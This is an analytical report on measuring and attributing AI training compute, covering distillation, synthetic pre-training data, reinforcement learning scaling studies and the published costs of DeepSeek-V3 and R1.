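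Distillation took 16,120 fewer GPU-hours than reinforcement learning. If an attribution rule assigned more than that amount of the teacher's training to this one student, distillation would take more compute. The teacher had also gone through reinforcement learning, which probably took more than the 17,920 GPU-hours needed for an 8-billion-parameter model, since the teacher was larger. Distillation would therefore probably take more compute if all of the teacher's training were assigned to one student, but less if it were divided among enough students. The higher scores from distillation don't depend on the attribution rule, and Alibaba already had the teacher, so distillation was clearly the better choice for the company.

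The Qwen team also argues that reinforcement learning failed to extend what the model could do. It cites the share of AIME problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share at 90.0% for 2024 and 83.3% for 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so distillation's gain is one problem per year. Its advantage in average scores is much better supported.

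*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports both FLOP and GPU-hours for each method it compares. Qwen3-8B graded answers from students with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested whether the first part of each answer was enough to learn from. They limited full on-policy distillation of the larger student to seven days on eight GPUs, or 1,344 GPU-hours, which allowed 60 training steps. For comparison, they fine-tuned students on answers that QwQ-32B, a larger Qwen model, had already written for a public dataset, so the experiment did not include generating them.

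### Pre-training on text that a model wrote

Synthetic text can also replace part of a student's pre-training data. In the usual method, a generator rewrites web pages in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation, says that developers of models including Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported using this method or gaining from it. Controlled experiments use much smaller students so that researchers can train many of them.

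The broadest of these studies, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web pages, rewritten pages and textbook chapters that a generator composed from keywords or outlines. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) tested the company's own method of rewriting selected pages in various styles. Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting instructions and generators. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* trained a generator to write text for its student.

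| Study | Generator | Student and training tokens | Result | Is generation counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 0.1–3 billion parameters; up to 200 billion tokens | Same loss as web text with 5–10 times less training | No |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1–14 billion in tests of the generator | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens; 3 and 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | About 7 points higher average accuracy than ordinary web text | No |
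| Niklaus and colleagues | 0.135–27 billion | 0.5–6.2 billion parameters; 21 billion tokens | Average score of 15.3 against 13.8 for the best web text, with a 1.2-billion-parameter student | GPU time reported separately |
| *Generating Pretraining Tokens* | Trained for the purpose | 0.4 and 1.1 billion parameters | Better than repeating the same web text | Yes, including the generator's training |

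Kang and colleagues got their speed-up with a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text, and only with larger amounts of training data. A student trained on rewritten pages alone learned no faster than one trained on web text, and a student trained on generated textbooks alone did clearly worse. A student trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the web-text student after about 20 billion tokens.

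BeyondWeb's 8-billion-parameter student needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy that the same model reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text. DatologyAI calls this 7.7 times faster training. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of pages, because DatologyAI selected its source pages for quality, while RedPajama is only lightly filtered.

A smaller experiment in the same report separates the two effects. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% after training twice on 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text. When the second pass used a rewritten version of that text, the model scored 49.2%, a gain of 3.7 points with no new source pages.

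### How much of the speed-up survives

Both headline speed-ups count only the student's training tokens and exclude the compute used to generate the synthetic data. The formulas for indirect compute allow a rough correction. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, training a 1-billion-parameter student takes 6 billion FLOP per token. A 7-billion-parameter generator takes 14 billion FLOP to write a token, and one training token in three is synthetic, so generation adds 4.7 billion FLOP per training token. Including this compute lowers the speed-up of 5–10 times to roughly 2.8–5.6 times.

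The saving could disappear when measured in GPU-hours. If utilisation is 40% for training and 5% for generation, each FLOP of generation takes eight times as long as a FLOP of training, and the speed-up becomes 0.7 to 1.4. A 3-billion-parameter student with the same reduction in tokens would still save time, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3, because training it takes more compute while generation takes the same amount.

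The same calculation is more favourable to BeyondWeb. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training mixture in its main comparisons. If an 8-billion-parameter model generated that text, the speed-up for the 8-billion-parameter student would fall from 7.7 times to 6.8 times measured in FLOP, and to 3.7 times measured in GPU-hours. These estimates assume that the student uses all the generated text exactly once. They leave out the compute for reading the source pages and training the generator. But a developer who reused the text would get the full speed-up for every student after the first.

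*Generating Pretraining Tokens* includes the compute used to train and run the generator. The total was 5.0 times the compute needed to train on repeated web text for the 400-million-parameter student and 2.6 times for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Generation explains only part of the increase, because the smaller student's own training took about 3.7 times as long as training on repeated text, and the larger student's about twice as long. The researchers accept the extra compute because they are studying what to do when human-written text runs out and repeating it brings little further improvement.

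*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) takes this approach further. It fixes the number of times a generator rewrites each document, then looks for the best 300-million-parameter student that unlimited training could produce. The method is sensible for studying a shortage of text, but it can't show whether generating the text was a good use of compute.

The estimated benefit also depends on the test. Kang and colleagues measured how well students predict ordinary English text, and found that about 30% rewritten text worked best. Niklaus and colleagues measured scores on question-answering tests, and found that 60% to 80% worked best. Their generators had rewritten pages as tables, mathematical problems and lists of questions, which look more like the tests than ordinary web pages do. Text rewritten as tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by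 18.7 points but lowered the score on a common-sense test from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better training text from text that merely matches the format of the tests. An estimate of the compute saved by synthetic text therefore applies only to the abilities that the study measured.

### Whether larger generators help

In most of the experiments on rewriting, using a larger generator helps the student only up to a modest size, which makes the compute for generation a less useful sign of how good a student is. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was consistently better for the student than text from the smallest model. The 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement, and its encyclopedia-style text was consistently worse.

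BeyondWeb reports a similar pattern at smaller sizes. Its students scored 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion, compared with 45.5% without synthetic text. BeyondWeb also compares four generators with 7 to 14 billion parameters from different developers. The generators' own benchmark scores ranged from 59.6% to 66.6%, but their students all scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the generator with the lowest benchmark score produced the best student.

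Niklaus and colleagues tested the widest range of generator sizes. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student on the outputs of Gemma 3 models. The student's average score was 13.80 with a generator of 270 million parameters, 15.31 with 1 billion, 15.06 with 4 billion, 14.68 with 12 billion and 14.76 with 27 billion. Repeating training with different random starting values changed scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the jump to 1 billion parameters is real, but some of the differences among the larger generators may be chance.

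Generation compute varied far more than the students' scores. Each generator wrote about 10.5 billion tokens, and by the 2 FLOP rule the largest used 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP, almost four times as much as training the student. The 1-billion-parameter generator used about a seventh of the student's training compute and produced a slightly better student than the largest generator did. Across all the combinations the researchers tried, generation time ranged from 8 GPU-days to more than 15 GPU-months. A regulator who added generation compute to each student's total would rank these students in almost the reverse order of their scores.

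The likely reason is that the source page supplies the facts. A DatologyAI experiment supports this explanation. Web page summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter model helped a student about as much (46.7%) as Cosmopedia did (47.1%). Cosmopedia is a dataset of textbooks and stories that Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, wrote mostly from its own knowledge. Much of the benefit in this case seems to come from putting the same information into fewer tokens.

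Variety in the generated text also appears to matter. Niklaus and colleagues compared generators of about the same size from six families, and the students trained on text from SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, performed best. Only 68% of a sample of SmolLM2's mathematical problems included a complete solution, compared with 100% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. But Qwen3's text was much more repetitive. In a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting tasks, which may also have contributed to its success. Neither varied output nor training on rewriting tasks depends much on how much compute went into the generator.

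These findings may not hold for large students. DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on more than 1,500 times as many tokens as any student in the comparisons of generator size. A large model that has already learned what ordinary pages contain might benefit from details that only a strong generator can add. There is also some evidence that rewriting itself helps less as students get larger. Kang and colleagues extrapolated from their results that larger models would do worse on purely rewritten text than on web text, and that a mixture with two-thirds rewritten text would do less well relative to one with a third as models grew.

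The findings are also mostly about rewriting. Kang and colleagues did not test larger generators on textbooks, where the generator has to supply the content. DeepSeek-R1's answers are similar, because the steps of a solution are not in the problem and have to come from the teacher. A teacher's ability probably matters much more for this kind of text than for rewriting.

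## Experiments on reinforcement learning compute

Through reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 learned to write the solutions that made it a good teacher. Much of the text a model generates during this training never changes its weights. Since 2025, researchers have measured how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. They disagree about whether this compute gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

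### One round of reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup for mathematics. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 answers, each up to about 14,000 tokens long.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
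3. The training program calculates an advantage for each answer, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Forward and backward passes over the answers shift the weights, so that tokens from answers with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from the others less so.

For an 8-billion-parameter model and full-length answers, generation takes 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per round and the update takes 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP.

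If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Generating these answers takes as much compute as generating any others of the same length, but they provide no training signal.

Such groups are common for problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. If the model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, all 16 answers get the same score with probability p^16 + (1 − p)^16. This probability is close to zero when p is 50%, but rises to 19% at 90%, 44% at 95% and 85% at 99%. It is also high for hard problems, at 72% when p is 2%. The share of wasted rollouts therefore grows as the model masters its training problems.

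Developers can drop groups of answers with identical scores before the update, which saves the 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training but not the 2 FLOP already used for generation. DAPO, a widely used training method, replaces them by generating answers to more problems until the batch is full. If half of all groups have identical scores, generation then takes 4 FLOP per parameter for every token that reaches an update. If more than two-thirds do, generation takes more compute than the updates.

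Choosing problems carefully reduces the waste. Khatri and colleagues permanently remove a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. *CoScale-RL* (2026) fine-tunes the model on more written solutions to hard problems, and uses a problem for reinforcement learning only when the model can sometimes solve it.

In the standard runs of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and 16 performed the updates. If every answer entered an update, the generating GPUs did about a quarter of the arithmetic, although they made up four-fifths of the hardware. Both groups worked continuously. After each update, the generating GPUs received the new weights and continued their unfinished answers with them.

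### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 GPUs to find out how performance depends on compute, and combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 answers to each. They fitted this curve to the share of correct answers:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

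R is the score after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In the largest run, B was 1.7. With that value, the model has made 76% of its possible gain by twice C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid. Training beyond that point adds to the compute total but hardly improves the score.

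That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the earliest part, gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run closely followed the curve. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pre-training, did much worse. When fitted to the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

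These forecasts extend only two to three times as far as the data behind them and cover problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on the 2024 AIME also rose steadily, but the researchers did not try to determine how well the gains carry over to other kinds of task.

The experiments also separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner.

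| Change to the method | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Higher ceiling: 61% instead of 52% |
| Newer formulas for the update (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's) | Higher ceiling |
| Leaving out groups with identical scores | Higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower early progress |
| More answers in each update | Higher ceiling, slower early progress |
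| Generating continuously instead of alternating with updates | Faster progress |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little effect |

Arithmetic precision matters because the GPUs used for generation and those used for training run different software and calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort the update.

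The effects of these choices are not independent, and a good recipe seems to tolerate the loss of any one of them. The researchers started from the complete recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most versions approached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. More precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that test, although it still helped Scout.

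Compute alone is therefore a weak guide to what reinforcement learning achieved. Two developers could train the same model for the same number of FLOP and approach different ceilings, 52% and 61%, because of a rounding problem. The starting model also matters. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

### Later scaling studies

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer should divide a fixed number of rollouts, which equals the problems per round times the answers per problem times the number of rounds. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best number of answers per problem increased with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per round, and problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, the best number rose to 512,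 and tests with up to 2,048 answers brought no further improvement.

On these easier problems, the additional answers mostly made the model more consistent. On problems that the model solved at most one time in 16, they helped it find rare correct solutions, and the best number of answers per problem levelled off earlier. Khatri and colleagues had found little difference between 8 and 32 answers per problem when the total number of answers per round stayed the same. The results are compatible because the later study tested much larger numbers per problem and also varied the total.

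Developers can also use part of the compute budget for scoring, for example by running a model that judges each step of an answer instead of only the final result. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes scoring compute when it compares ways to divide a roughly fixed total.

Forecasts across larger increases in compute have worked outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games and predicted results at up to 100 times the compute of the experiments used to fit the forecasts. The predictions worked for a rating based on how often one agent outscored another, but not for the average game score. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that every reinforcement learning task has a scaling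 law. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the reliability of forecasts for language models varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

### Whether it buys more than pre-training

In 2025, Epoch AI and co-authors from Google DeepMind argued that a FLOP of reasoning training had improved capability more than a FLOP of pre-training. Their main example compares GPT-4o with the strongest setting of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Their second example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

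| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard competition mathematics against 50% | Benchmark results |
| OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o | A guess, which the essay acknowledges |
| Reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute | Also an acknowledged guess |
| Using that compute for more pre-training would have changed little | Plausible, but no experiment tested it |
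| R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME in 8,000 steps | DeepSeek's results, although DeepSeek gives 15.6% as the starting score |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training | An outside estimate, probably about ten times too high |

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts DeepSeek's reinforcement learning at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the 3 × 10^24 it gives for pre-training the base model. That estimate assumes that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek's published settings limit R1-Zero to about 2.1 × 10^11. At the same compute per token, that is at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of pre-training. Khatri and colleagues put the share at 3.75%, based on 100,000 GPU-hours, but they appear to be comparing GPU-hours, which would make the share larger than it is in FLOP. The lower figure strengthens Epoch AI's argument,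 because it means the same improvement took less compute.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tries to measure the advantage by fitting a curve that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, then using it to estimate how much pre-training compute would have produced the reasoning model's score. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Estimates for other models and tests varied widely around tenfold.

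Some of that gain comes from using more compute to answer each question. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Epoch AI compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally, assuming that the newer model is simply the older one with reasoning training added. Splitting a tenfold gain equally gives each a factor of about three, so reasoning training improved the model as much as adding twice the original pre-training compute would have. Epoch AI thinks it increased actual compute by less than 20%, which would make each FLOP of reasoning training at least ten times as effective as a FLOP of pre-training. Nearly every number in this calculation is uncertain, but reasoning training would still be more effective per FLOP even if the errors were considerable.

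The advantage of reasoning also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken showed very little. Mathematics benefited much more, partly because a program can check the answers.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score without enabling it to solve any problem it could not solve before. Researchers test for this by giving the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the average success rate for a single attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

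Pass@1 and Pass@1024 can move in opposite directions. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training reduces that 1% to zero, the problem's contribution to Pass@1 hardly changes, but its contribution to Pass@1024 drops to zero. Raising another problem's success rate from 10% to 60% greatly improves Pass@1 and leaves Pass@1024 unchanged.

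Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most comparisons, training raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025. This pattern supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use methods it already had.

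Longer runs have provided evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. ProRL, a 2025 experiment, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found wider coverage in one case, a planning task called BoxNet on which the original model rarely succeeded. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's Pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

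Qwen answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different methods it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model had not used in any of its answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 original answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a binary search.

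A method missing from 16 of the original model's answers isn't necessarily new. If the model used a method 5% of the time, 44% of sets of 16 answers would not include it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues show mathematically that changing the frequencies of existing methods can either widen or narrow the range of problems solved in a given number of attempts. So neither the higher score on BoxNet nor the apparently new methods prove that training created an ability.

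Greater reliability is still valuable, so the dispute does not show that the compute was wasted. Someone who can't recognise a correct answer gets little from a model that finds it once in a hundred attempts, and for some purposes raising that rate to 50% is as good as a new ability. However, the dispute suggests that much of what reinforcement learning brings out depends on pre-training.

### How little a rollout teaches

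In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord explains why reinforcement learning might become a poor use of compute. In pre-training, the model predicts every token and learns from the correct one. Ord estimates that this provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score provides at most 1 bit for a whole answer. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an answer of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for a long task that requires a million.

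A score provides the maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, because the result is then hardest to predict. It provides 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A problem that the model always solves provides no information, which is also why groups with identical scores are useless.

Ord acknowledges that these are limits on what the model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Scores for partial success can provide more information. The information also differs in value, because whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a careless internet comment. He suggests that reinforcement learning can produce great skill in a narrow area but less of the breadth that came from pre-training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' results partly agree. Training on mathematics consistently improved mathematics scores,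 but on many other tasks the same training data moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's charts to estimate how much performance improves with reinforcement learning compute. Increasing this compute 100-fold raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a 100-fold increase in the compute used for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord combines this with earlier estimates of how compute for answering compares with pre-training compute, and concludes that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute helps roughly as much as a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

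Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is limited. OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from the compute axis of its original chart, and the slopes depend on a few data points. Better methods can also change the slopes. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's score rose more than twice as steeply as that of an older method, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI adds that some tasks become possible only after more reinforcement learning, no matter how much compute the earlier model uses to answer. Ord's conversion to pre-training is even weaker, because one of the estimates it relies on comes from board games.

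Low information per token also can't explain the shallow slope by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, its curve would move to the right but remain equally steep. For the slope to be shallower, the information gained per FLOP would have to keep falling as training continued. Longer answers or problems the model has nearly mastered could cause that.

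Even if Ord's estimate is right, the first FLOP of reinforcement learning can be worth far more than a FLOP of pre-training. His figures imply that a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning equals a tenfold increase in pre-training. If P and R are the compute already used for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the gains are logarithmic and independent, then:

value of one more RL FLOP ÷ value of one more pre-training FLOP = P ÷ 3R

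When reinforcement learning has used 2% as much compute as pre-training, an additional FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth about 17 FLOPs of pre-training. The two are worth the same when reinforcement learning has used a third as much compute as pre-training. When both have used the same amount, an additional FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth only a third of a FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI's examples come from the lower end of this range and Ord's warning concerns the upper end, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to.

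The gains from pre-training and reinforcement learning are probably not independent, however. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint law for the two stages. With the same reinforcement learning compute, models that predicted text better after pre-training earned higher rewards, and more pre-training data made rewards rise faster. The law also implies that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning increases with total compute. The calculations stop at 10^21 FLOP, and the largest training runs use at least 100,000 times as much, so the results don't establish the best share for a leading model. But they are a reason to distrust any fixed ratio for converting one kind of compute into the other.

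### Whether compute kept growing tenfold

Epoch AI and its co-authors also wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. The figure comes from one pair of models. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and showed a chart in which o3 had ten times the training compute. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI inferred that the chart measured only reasoning training, because a model trained with as little total compute as the chart's lowest value could hardly have scored 25% on the AIME. Epoch AI predicted in the same analysis that reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and that its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, in line with total training compute.

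Later evidence is indirect, but it fits that prediction better than continued tenfold growth. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord compares the number of tokens that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) needed to reach the same scores, and infers another tenfold increase between the two models. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) describes AI companies as concentrating on further increases. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports second-hand that Cursor used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 coding model than was used to pre-train the base model.

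Growth in reinforcement learning compute must have slowed once it reached a similar size to pre-training compute. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, whereas an increase from 1% to 10% of pre-training raises the total by only about 9%. If growth had continued at even the slower end of the claimed range, compute for reasoning training would have grown about 4,000-fold between the release of o3 in April 2025 and October 2026. If o3's reinforcement learning used a tenth as much compute as its pre-training, as Ord supposes for illustration, reinforcement learning would then use 400 times o3's pre-training compute. At fourfold growth a year, total training compute would have increased only eightfold over the same period.

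## What developers have disclosed about their models

Most figures for a model's training compute come from its developer. A technical report usually gives the number of parameters and training tokens, the GPU-hours of the final run, or both. Few developers disclose the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data or reward models.

The table gives figures from developers or outside estimates for the main cases, along with simple calculations based on them. The last column lists compute that these figures do not cover.

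| Model | Reported | Calculated | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens, 2.79 million GPU-hours | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training | Research and trial runs; R1's training; probably the expert models |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% of V3's pre-training hours | V3's own training; trials with a smaller model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training above 10% of pre-training cost | At least 266,000 GPU-hours, if the ratio refers to V3's pre-training | Unclear whether the specialist models count |
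| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash | Active parameters and tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training | Specialist models; distillation |
| MiniMax-M1 | 258,048 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning; 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pre-training | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the continued pre-training | Original pre-training of the base model |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million GPU-hours | 1.1–2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 15–35% utilisation | Split between training stages |
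| Apertus-70B | 70 billion parameters, about 15 trillion tokens, about 6 million GPU-hours | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Work by any outside models |
| phi-4 | GPT-4o wrote training text | Generation about 25% of pre-training compute (Epoch AI's estimate) | GPT-4o's training |
| Smaller Llama 4 models | Behemoth was the teacher | No amount for the teacher | Training and running Behemoth |
| Gemma | Distillation in pre-training | No amount for the teacher | Training and running the teacher |
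| Qwen3-8B | 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation | A tenth of the hours for reinforcement learning | Teacher's training; student's earlier training |
| Kimi K2 | Models generated tasks and environments | No amount for this work | Generating and testing the tasks |
| Olmo 3 32B | $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour | 1.375 million GPU-hours | Work by any outside models |
| Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning about equal to pre-training | A ratio only | Both absolute amounts |

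### DeepSeek-V3 and the six-million-dollar figure

The claim that DeepSeek trained a leading system for about $6 million refers to DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the work into 2,664,000 H800-hours of pre-training, 119,000 hours of training on longer texts and 5,000 hours of post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that this covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

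The pre-training figure is credible because it is consistent with the parameter and token counts that DeepSeek also published. By the 6 FLOP rule, pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 35% of what the H800s could have done in the reported hours at their 16-bit peak. Much of the arithmetic used a faster 8-bit format, and utilisation was 23% of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use. Both values are ordinary for a large run. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours, the 16-bit figure would have been an impossible 350%. The check is less useful for catching small errors, since a claim of 3.7 million hours would have implied 25% utilisation, which is also normal.

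*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with a general model of training costs. It predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, but only $2.9 million. Most of the difference in dollars comes from the implied price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

The 5,000 hours of post-training are harder to interpret because V3 learned from several other DeepSeek models at this stage. DeepSeek trained expert models for fields such as code and mathematics, using fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and answers from an internal version of R1. These models then generated solutions, and DeepSeek kept the best for fine-tuning V3. For tasks such as creative writing, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and people checked them. DeepSeek also trained a reward model from V3 checkpoints.

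The 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for V3's post-training most likely cover V3's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not the training of the experts. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 10 GPU-hours per step, and DeepSeek describes hundreds of steps for an expert. At R1-Zero's rate, 500 steps for one expert would take all 5,000 hours. Shorter answers would have reduced the time, but training the experts would probably still have taken more than 5,000 GPU-hours in total.

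*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) criticises the $6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 for leaving out R1. It calls this kind of omission the distillation loophole, because a developer can make a model look cheap by counting the student's training and ignoring the teacher's. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would raise V3's total by about 5%, to $5.87 million.

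The addition is small because R1 started from V3's pre-trained weights, which the $5.576 million already covers. The calculation assumes that the internal version of R1 used the same base model and took about as long to train as the released one. If the internal version used a different base model, the cost of pre-training that model would have to be added too.

A 5% increase in compute is a poor measure of how much V3 gained from R1. When DeepSeek tested this kind of data on V2.5, the model's score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its answers to the mathematics problems also nearly doubled in length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens.

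The excluded research probably cost much more than R1. If V3's final run accounted for between 9.6% of DeepSeek's research spending, Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, and 22.6%, their estimate for MiniMax, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. Those percentages cover all of a company's released models over about a year, so they are only a rough guide to one project.

### The cost of R1

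DeepSeek first published R1's training cost in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The January version had not included it, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* gives three amounts:

| Work | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
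| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 covers only the further training of an existing model. CTV News reported it alongside a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, but Altman was referring to building models from the start. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both note that the base model, V3, was a separate expense. The Decoder adds that outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

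DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero is consistent with its training settings. The limits on answer length cap the run's compute at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of what the GPUs could have done at their 16-bit peak. Most answers were presumably shorter than the limit, so actual utilisation was lower, as expected when a model spends much of its time generating text.

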